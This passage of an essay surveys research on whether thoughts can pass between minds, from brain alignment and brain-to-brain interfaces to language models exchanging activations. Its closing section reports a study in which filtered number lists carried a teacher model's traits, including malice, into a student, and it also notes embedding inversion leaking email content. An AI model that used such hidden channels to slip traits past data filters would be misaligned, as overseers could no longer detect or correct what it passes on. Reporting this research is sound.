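They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Some networks learn by predicting which things occur together, and in the best case the similarity between their patterns for *a* and *b* is, apart from a constant:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))]

Suppose pharmacies appear in 1% of scenes, medicines in 2% and both in 0.5%. They occur together 0.005 / (0.01 × 0.02) = 25 times as often as they would by chance, so their similarity is log 25, or about 3.2. If each picture matched exactly one sentence and each sentence exactly one picture, these frequencies would be the same in pictures and sentences, and so would the similarities.

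Real pictures and sentences don't correspond like this. Huh and colleagues note that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that words may never capture what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse.

To test the hypothesis, they took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, they listed the ten nearest pictures according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, then measured what share of the two lists matched. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16, or 1.6 matches out of ten. With 1,024 pairs, chance would give about 0.1 matches out of ten, so the models agreed much more than chance would predict, but most of the neighbours they listed were still different.

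### Translation without a dictionary

Haxby's rotations needed moments of film that everyone had seen. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, showed that text models can be matched without shared examples. They used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole passages of text. They gave their system a million embeddings from each of two models, with different texts for each model, and no information about which passage any embedding came from.

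The system learns to translate in both directions. One part learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and training adjusts the translator until this becomes difficult. An embedding translated there and back must also end up close to where it started, and translation must preserve the similarities between embeddings. When Jha and colleagues dropped either of these last two requirements, the translator almost never found the right passage. The method depends on the embeddings being unevenly spaced, like Ruth's three concepts, because it could not identify the correct match if they were as evenly spaced as the three colours.

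In 20 translations among five text models, the translated embedding was closer to the correct one than to any of 8,191 others in 82 to 100% of cases. Some of these models were so similar that their embeddings hardly needed translating, but for others the success rate without translation was zero. A simpler method, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses only linear maps.

The translated embeddings kept enough detail to be a security risk. Jha and colleagues fed them into a system that turns embeddings back into text. When they tried this on a set of company emails, the output for the best pair of models revealed some information about the original email in 80% of cases. One email about an expense report ready for approval came out as a garbled sentence about an upcoming expense statement.

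The method has limits that would matter if it were used on brains. Accuracy on medical records ranged from 1% to 100%, depending on the pair of models. For translation to or from CLIP, a model trained on both pictures and text, it ranged from 0% to 72%. In one test, accuracy fell from 81% to 1% when the method had 10,000 embeddings from one of the models instead of 50,000. All the models had learned from large amounts of text, so their training was much more alike than two people's experiences are.

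### How much do the models really share?

In 2026, several groups questioned the evidence for convergence between pictures and text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two ways large models can seem more alike than they are. Some similarity scores rise by chance when patterns contain more numbers. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper models have more layers to choose from. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions and measuring how much similarity remained.

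Before the correction, a common measure based on all the distances at once had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability. After the correction, the correlation fell to 0.45, and the researchers found no systematic increase in the measure with model size. The overlap between lists of neighbours still correlated with ability, at about 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly share neighbours but not distances.

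*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argued that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. It compared the shortest networks of links that join all the items, and found that these also became more alike in more capable models. The trend weakened when the lengths of the links had to match too. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88% of the links that two models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this test adds little to the earlier one. It also showed that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a trend because of how it handles the choice of layers, and it treats convergence in overall distances as an open question.

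How much detail the models share matters more for mind reading than these trends do. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the neighbour test with more items. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours in a set of 1,024 items, but only 0.8% in a set of 15 million. In a small collection, both models may match a photograph of a car with the only other car. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Two vision models or two language models still agreed fairly well as the collection grew.

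Agreement stayed steady when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, so the models share broad categories. Koepke and colleagues then compared how models order all the distances between pictures. A vision model and a language model agreed only 51 to 58% as much as two vision models did. Longer captions increased agreement only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions doesn't fully explain the gap. Part of the gap may come from how the captions are worded, since *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) points out that some language models are much less consistent than others in how they represent different captions of the same scene.

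Language models that represent a question similarly may still process it differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 language models. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.875 in the layers before it became possible to detect whether the answer would be correct, and 0.274 in the layers after. However, untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 with one another, while trained models scored 0.612 in the same comparison. A high score can therefore come from how the networks are built, so it is weak evidence that they have learned the same concepts.

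### Shared words or a shared world

People who speak the same language could have similar codes because they use the same words or because they live among the same things. Research on colour suggests that either might be enough. Huh and colleagues compared the layout of colours in language models trained only on text with a layout based on which colours appear together in photographs. Both roughly matched the way people perceive colours.

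*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* reports a similar result for people. Some participants judged how similar photographs were to each other, and others did the same for sentences. The two sets of judgments produced similar layouts. The researchers then used each layout to predict how the brains of eight other people responded to the photographs. The best correlations were 0.36 for photographs and 0.35 for sentences.

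Tang and Huth used silent films to align people's brains, so two people don't have to hear the same words for researchers to align them. But their participants already spoke English, and a lifetime of using the same words could have made their codes more alike. Wang (2025) used one decoding system for 159 people and four languages, but the common space came from a language model trained on many languages. The brains might not have aligned without that model, so the result doesn't establish that the code is independent of any particular language.

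Language probably matters more for concepts that nobody can point to. Ruth and Omar can both see the pharmacy, but they must have learned about freedom of speech mostly from what other people say. Laakso and Cottrell's results also suggest that shared names can make codes more similar. Their networks had different "senses", but all of them had to learn the same five colour words, and they ended up with similar layouts.

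An alignment based on films or stories is least reliable for thoughts that depend on private experience. In the two-unit example, the pharmacy and the bakery were enough to find football because all three lay on the same flat sheet. But if Ruth's memory of a particular pharmacist uses a third dimension, and the shared concepts don't differ along it, we can't use them to tell which of Omar's patterns corresponds to her memory.

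## Can a thought pass directly from one mind to another?

Lupyan and Clark expect "good old-fashioned telepathy" to fail because nobody has agreed on a format for thoughts. They compare telepathy with email, which works because engineers agreed on formats for letters and pictures. When Ruth emails Omar a photograph, his computer can display it only because both machines use the same rules for turning pictures into numbers. If a device copied a pattern from Ruth's brain into Omar's, the pattern would probably mean nothing to him, and Lupyan and Clark aren't sure it would still make sense to Ruth a year later.

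Lupyan and Clark think people's concepts become more alike because they learn and use a language together, and grow less alike when they stop. They therefore reject the idea that people who share a language must already have matching thoughts, which their words simply carry across.

They consider three ways around the missing format. A device could turn Ruth's thoughts into English and send Omar the words, but they call this a fancy form of texting. It would not help her communicate with someone who spoke no English, and her words would be as ambiguous as ever. In *When Two Become One*, Zohny and Savulescu (2024) imagine a simple version in which a woman called Sarah wears a headband that recognises the brain activity that goes with "yes", "no" and "I love you", and her partner hears the words in a copy of her voice through an earpiece. Zohny and Savulescu think people could build this with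 existing technology, but Sarah could also just say the words.

Alternatively, a computer could convert everyone's brain activity into a universal format. Lupyan and Clark can imagine this working for general states, such as enthusiasm or indifference, and perhaps for mental images, but not for arbitrary thoughts. Finally, people could agree in advance what each signal will mean, as with Morse code. They would have to learn this code first, and they already have one in language, which they learned as small children.

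For someone who is paralysed and can't speak, sending words is a bigger gain than the phrase "fancy texting" suggests. But it would not let people share thoughts they can't put into words, which is much of what telepathy is supposed to offer.

### Translating instead of copying

Two computers that use different file formats can still exchange a file if a program converts it. Similarly, telepathy might need only a good translation between Ruth's code and Omar's. Research on aligning brains suggests that a rough translation is possible, at least for pictures and the gist of stories.

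Most of that research relied on people seeing or hearing the same things. Nakamura, Kaji and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised method for representation transfer from one brain to another*, tried to remove this requirement. They compressed each person's fMRI responses to pictures into points on a high-dimensional sphere, so that similar responses lay close together. They picked out points at the centers of clusters and matched one person's clusters with another's using only the distances between them. Then they calculated the rotation or reflection that best lined up the matched points. In some cases, the result was similar to a translation based on pictures that both people had seen. The researchers could also reconstruct pictures from a person's scans without training a decoder on that person.

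A universal format may not be necessary either. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs, but a translator would need only 99 maps if it converted everyone's patterns into one chosen person's code and then into the recipient's.

Lupyan and Clark therefore seem too pessimistic about translating pictures and general meanings, though their doubts about arbitrary thoughts still stand. A translation that keeps the waitress but loses the ice cream parlour would be a poor way to share an exact thought. All this work also sent the translated pattern to a computer, and nobody has written one into a second person's brain.

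### Linked brains

Lupyan and Clark are more hopeful about a link between brains that helps people coordinate their actions. Two people carrying a sofa around a corner need signals that get the other person to push or lift at the right moment, but they don't need to have the same concept of a sofa. If communication is mainly a way of coordinating action, such a link could be useful even if it never copied a thought.

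Lupyan and Clark imagine connecting two people at a young age through a two-way channel whose signals have no agreed meaning. As the pair did schoolwork, moved furniture and fell in love, their brains might learn to use the channel. As far as Lupyan and Clark knew, nobody had tried this on humans or other animals.

People who hope to send thoughts directly between minds base their hopes on the brain's ability to learn new kinds of signal. People who wear a small device that vibrates when they face north report that they soon just know which way home is. Blind people can learn to recognise objects using a camera that stimulates the tongue. But the direction of north is fixed, and the camera always converts a given scene in the same way. A signal from another brain might be harder to learn, especially if the way that brain encodes thoughts changes over time.

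Zohny and Savulescu describe a more ambitious proposal that Paul Churchland made more than forty years ago, for an implant that would turn brain activity into microwaves and encourage nerve fibres to grow into it. People with such implants might exchange information as easily as the two halves of one brain do. In a 1989 book, Churchland imagined a hockey team that trained and played with the players' brains linked. He thought the players might come to understand one another far better than they could by talking, because he considered language a limited means of communication. Lupyan and Clark think a link would be useful because, like language, it would help people act together despite the differences in how they think.

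The two halves of a brain cooperate without words, but they grow up together in one body and have the same experiences. Two adults linked by implants would have none of these advantages. Linking children, as Lupyan and Clark suggest, would come a little closer to those conditions.

The two views may be closer than they look. If a hockey player learns which signals mean that a teammate is about to pass to the left, the player's brain has learned part of the teammate's code, much as a decoder would. After ten years, it might have learned a lot more. Whether the players would then share thoughts, or just predict each other's movements very well, would depend on what else they could learn from the signals.

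### One bit at a time

Experiments on people have so far used signals with agreed meanings. *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* (Rao, Stocco and colleagues, 2014) describes the video game in which one person's brain activity made another person's hand press a button. Three pairs took part, with the players about a mile apart. The sender imagined moving a hand to shoot down rockets and rested when a friendly supply plane appeared.

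The pairs hit 83%, 25% and 38% of the rockets, but none when the researchers turned the magnetic coil over so that its pulse no longer moved the receiver's hand. The first pair also shot down 38% of the planes. The second pair was no better than chance at telling rockets from planes because the computer could not detect when the sender was imagining the movement, though the receiver's hand still responded reliably to the pulses.

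One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In each block of 10 or 16 turns, the sender passed about 4 to 13 bits to the receiver.

*Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies* (Grau, Ginhoux and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment that sent the words "hola" and "ciao" from India to France. A screen showed the sender a series of ones and zeros. The sender imagined moving their hands for a one and their feet for a zero. In France, a robot held a magnetic coil against the back of the receiver's head. For a one, the pulse made the receiver see a flash of light, called a phosphene. For a zero, the robot turned the coil by 90 degrees and the receiver saw nothing.

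About 11% of the bits were wrong in the first transmission and 4% in the second. Each word needed 20 bits, so with an 11% error rate a single copy would have arrived intact only about 10% of the time (0.89²⁰). The researchers therefore sent seven copies of each word and took a majority vote on each bit, which raises the chance of recovering the whole word to about 93% if errors are independent. Both words arrived correctly, but at two bits a minute each took more than an hour, according to the magazine Guernica.

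Grau and colleagues call this "mind-to-mind" communication because both people were conscious of their part in it. But neither had to think "hello", since the sender copied bits from a screen and the receiver reported flashes. The researchers had also scrambled the bits, so the receiver could not have worked out the word from the flashes alone.

In *Playing 20 Questions with the Mind* (2015), Stocco, Prat and colleagues came closer to a conversation. One person was given an object, such as a dog, from a list of eight. The other person used a mouse to choose questions such as "Can it fly?" The first person answered by looking at one of two lights that flickered at different rates, which produced different rhythms in the visual cortex. The questioner saw a phosphene if the answer was yes. Three answers were enough to identify any object on the list.

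Five pairs found the right object in 72% of games, compared with 18% when a plastic spacer weakened the pulse and 12.5% expected from guessing. The computer read about 94% of answers correctly, and the questioner interpreted about 94% of the pulses correctly, so roughly 88% of answers got through. Winning required all three answers to be right, which would happen in about 68% of games (0.88³), close to the observed 72%. But the system detected which light the person was looking at and had no information about the object itself.

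In *BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2019), five groups of three people played a game like Tetris. Two senders could see whether a falling block needed to be rotated. Each looked at a light to send a yes or no to a receiver, who could not see the bottom of the screen and answered in the same way. The senders then had a chance to correct a mistake. The groups got 81% of the blocks right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

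The researchers secretly made one sender unreliable by reversing that person's messages when necessary, so that the messages were wrong in 10 of the 16 rounds. Over the session, the receivers came to rely more on the other sender. This is a small step towards the learning that Lupyan and Clark have in mind, but the receivers already knew what a flash meant and were learning only whom to trust.

Other studies have changed the equipment or made the link two-way. *Non-invasive transmission of sensorimotor information in humans* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2017) used focused ultrasound instead of magnetic pulses to stimulate the part of the receiver's brain that handles touch in the left or right hand. In *Human-to-human closed-loop control* (Mashat, Li and Zhang, 2017), one person's intention triggered a movement in a second person's hand, and the second person's muscle response then triggered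 a movement in the first person's hand. Responses were 85% accurate in six pairs.

None of this work has moved far beyond sending yes-or-no signals. A 2021 review, *Direct Communication Between Brains*, describes applications that still send binary information. A January 2026 review, *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms*, still uses Grau and colleagues' experiment and BrainNet as examples of communication between human brains. In June 2026, Bentley wrote in *Can your brain talk to others while asleep?* that there was still no way to transfer imagined scenes or high-level thoughts into another brain.

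### Why writing is harder than reading

An instrument can be precise enough to read a thought from a brain but too imprecise to write one. In the earlier example with two units, Omar's patterns were (−1, 4) for the pharmacy, (−2, 3) for the bakery and (−4, −1) for football. Suppose a sensor can measure only the sum of the two units. The sum is 3 for the pharmacy, 1 for the bakery and −5 for football, so we can tell which of the three he is thinking about. Now suppose a coil can only add the same amount to both units. Starting from rest, it can produce patterns such as (1, 1) or (2, 2), but none of Omar's three.

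The problem is much worse in a real brain. A concept may involve millions of neurons mixed in with others that do different jobs. A decoder can sample a few of them, or average over many, and use a language model to fill in the gaps. A magnetic pulse affects a whole patch of cortex at once. Rao and colleagues note that magnetic stimulation works only on areas close to the skull, at few sites and with poor resolution. Safety rules also limit how quickly pulses can be sent. Rao's team left at least 20 seconds between pulses, which capped their system at three bits a minute, and the BrainNet team left eight seconds.

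A decoder can also use any activity that reliably accompanies a thought, even if that activity has no effect on the rest of the brain, but a device that writes a thought has to produce activity that the brain uses. Researchers know much more about how the brain represents movements and sights than about how it represents abstract ideas, so Rao and colleagues expected brain-to-brain links to be limited to movement, sight and sound in the near future. Jiang and colleagues suggest delivering concepts by stimulating areas that handle more complex information, but this would require knowing which pattern to produce.

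The receiving brain might fill in part of a thought itself. In the experiments on fear memories in mice, shining light on a small group of marked cells was enough to bring back a memory that involved many regions. A device that activated a few of Omar's pharmacy cells might remind him of the pharmacy. But the mice already had the memory, and the researchers had marked its cells as it formed. To tell Omar something new, such as that the pharmacy now closes at seven, the device would have to combine concepts in a way his brain had not combined them before. To make him believe it, the device would also have to fit it in with his other beliefs.

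### The Hogan twins

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are joined at the head, and brain scans show what looks like a thin band of tissue between their brains. Their neurosurgeon believes it connects one girl's thalamus to the other's. The thalamus, deep in the brain, passes on signals from most of the senses. For *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?*, Dominus (2011) showed one image to neuroscientists. Many thought a working connection was likely, though some of them were reluctant to confirm the exact anatomy.

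When the twins were two, the neurosurgeon covered Krista's eyes and flashed a strobe light in Tatiana's. Electrodes on Krista's scalp picked up a strong response from the back of her head, where the brain processes vision. The same thing happened when the twins switched roles. This is the best evidence that signals cross between them, but the results were never published, and scalp electrodes show only roughly where in the brain a response comes from.

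Dominus spent five days with the family when the girls were four. Once, she tickled Tatiana's foot where Krista couldn't see it. Tatiana turned and smiled, and then Krista said "Now do me." Another time Krista gulped down some juice, and Tatiana put her hand below her breastbone and said "Whoa!" These observations are suggestive, but the girls' heads are joined, so one can feel the other move, and Krista may have been responding to Tatiana's turn.

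Most of the other evidence comes from the family or from television. Cochrane (2020), in *A Case of Shared Consciousness*, found no thorough scientific report on the twins and warns that documentaries pick the most entertaining moments. According to the reports Cochrane collects, Tatiana can tell what Krista's eyes are seeing when her own are covered, and Krista can do the same for one of Tatiana's eyes. Their mother says that when one gets angry, so does the other.

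Such stories can be unreliable. The family told Dominus that Krista liked ketchup and that Tatiana tried to scrape it off her own tongue when Krista ate it. In a later documentary, Tatiana liked ketchup and Krista objected. Their tastes may have changed, or someone may have mixed up the twins.

In a 2017 documentary, the twins said that they talk to each other in their heads. Cochrane suggests testing this by asking them to agree silently on a number between one and a thousand and then say it aloud at the same moment. If each picked a number at random, they would match once in a thousand attempts on average. They could cheat by signalling with small movements, but it would be hard to signal a three-digit number that way.

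Even if all the reports are true, the twins may not share a code for concepts. If the connection is between their thalami, it could carry signals from the eyes, skin and tongue before either girl's cortex has processed their meaning. Each could then interpret the signals in her own way, which would explain how they could taste the same ketchup and disagree about it. Silent conversation might work similarly if one twin's inner speech reached the other as something like sound, in which case they would be communicating in English. The twins' brains have also been connected since before birth, so they have developed together for years, as two strangers with implants would not have.

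### Whose thought is it?

Philosophers distinguish two people having the same kind of experience from two people sharing a single experience. Two people who both have headaches, for example, have the same kind of experience but two separate headaches. Cochrane argues that the Hogan twins probably do share some single experiences, so that one event of feeling a touch belongs to both girls, though each also has experiences of her own. He compares this to a musical note that one person hears as part of a major chord and another as part of a minor chord. The two chords sound different, but the note could be the same.

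Cochrane's argument has a weak point: it depends on the claim that the brain processes the content of each conscious experience locally, but even simple perceptions can involve activity in many regions. The strobe test also doesn't establish whether the twins share one experience. If each girl's own visual cortex responds to the light, they may have two similar experiences with a common cause. Cochrane accepts that the twins' behaviour and their reports about themselves can't show which is true.

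MacDonald, in *Why You Can't Read My Mind*, thinks that the question of who owns a thought makes telepathy incoherent. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a red ball, and Omar then has the same thought. MacDonald says that if the thought in Omar's head is his own, his having it doesn't show that anything was transferred, and if it is Ruth's, one thought is somehow in two heads.

The first option isn't as bad as MacDonald suggests. When Ruth emails Omar a photograph, his computer makes a new copy, but we still say she sent it to him, because her original caused his copy. Researchers can test for this kind of causation by breaking the link, as Rao and colleagues did when they turned the coil over and the receivers stopped hitting rockets. If Omar thought of a red ball whenever Ruth did while the link was on, but never while it was off, we would have good evidence that her thoughts were causing his.

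Omar might still be unsure whose thought it was. MacDonald describes thought insertion, a symptom of schizophrenia in which people are aware of thoughts in their own minds but believe someone else is the author. A person with a brain link could make the opposite mistake and take someone else's thought for their own. According to *TechnoBrainBodies-in-Cultures*, Trimper and colleagues list ownership of transmitted thoughts among the ethical problems of such links. The existing experiments avoid this confusion because a phosphene doesn't feel like an idea, and the receivers whose hands jerked never felt a desire to press the button.

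### Models that exchange activations

Copying a state exactly is impossible with brains but easy with language models. As a model processes text, its attention mechanism stores numbers for each token in a cache. If we move this cache to another copy of the same model, the second copy will continue exactly as if it had processed the text itself. This is telepathy in the traditional sense, and it works because the two copies have the same weights and so encode information in the same way.

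In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Zou, Yang and colleagues had several copies of a model work on a problem together, with one making a plan, for example, and another criticising it. The copies did their intermediate steps in activations and passed on their caches instead of writing to one another. Accuracy was up to 14.6% higher than with a single model or with copies that exchanged text, and the system produced at least 70% fewer tokens.

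Different models have different codes, so copying a cache directly from one to another may not work. Fu, Min and colleagues, in *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), trained a small network to translate one model's cache and merge it with another's. The second model then answered questions about 3 to 5% more accurately than when the first model sent it text, and about twice as fast. The researchers had to train the translator for the models they wanted to connect, much as neuroscientists have to align two people's brains.

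Related models may need less translation. Ramesh and Li, in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025), paused one model partway through its processing and combined its activation with one from another model. In one test, only the other model had read which landmark someone was visiting, and the paused model had to name the country. The method improved results by up to 27% over sending text, with less than a quarter of the computing power and no extra training. The main experiments used models from Meta's Llama family, which may already have had similar codes.

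These gains are real but smaller than the idea of telepathy might suggest. An activation of 4,096 16-bit numbers contains 65,536 bits, while a single token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17. Receiving nearly 4,000 times as many bits leaves a model far less than 4,000 times better informed, because much of an activation is irrelevant to the task and a few well-chosen words can convey most of what matters. Language models also learn from text, so they are unusually good at putting what they represent into words and at using what they read. People might gain more from a direct link when they want to share something hard to describe, such as how to hold a violin bow.

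### Owls in the numbers

Models can also pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated data. Cloud, Le and colleagues called this subliminal learning in a 2025 paper of that name. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output containing anything but numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 of the lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

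Harmful traits spread in the same way. The researchers used a teacher that had become generally malicious after training on insecure computer code, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student were different models. The exceptions were GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which could influence each other and, according to the paper, had started from the same weights. This suggests that the numbers contained no message about owls that any reader could pick up. The student also showed no preference for owls when the researchers put the lists in its prompt instead of training it on them.

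A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a teacher model and a student model each have two weights, *a* and *b*, which start at 0. The numbers a model writes depend on *a* + *b*, and its liking for owls depends on *b* alone. We make the teacher love owls by raising its *b* to 1, which also raises *a* + *b* to 1. We then train the student to match the teacher's numbers. Training adjusts both weights equally, because they affect the numbers equally, and stops at *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.5. The student now likes owls half as much as the teacher does, though we trained it only on numbers.

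Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the original model into the teacher, and let J be the table of derivatives that shows how the model's outputs respond to its weights. If the student starts from the original weights, and we train it to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first small step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with Δ is proportional to |JΔ|², which can't be negative. This step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the training data is about, and it moves the student closer whenever their outputs differ. In a model with different starting weights, the weights that affect the numbers may have other functions, so this isn't guaranteed.

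Subliminal learning depends on the shared storage that makes it hard to change one belief without affecting others. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025) that small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed it.

The student acquires something closer to a lasting preference than to a thought it has at a particular moment, and it does so without receiving any sentence or idea about owls. Nothing similar should work between Ruth and Omar, because their brains did not start out with identical connections. Ruth can let Omar know that she loves owls by telling him, but not by giving him a list of numbers.
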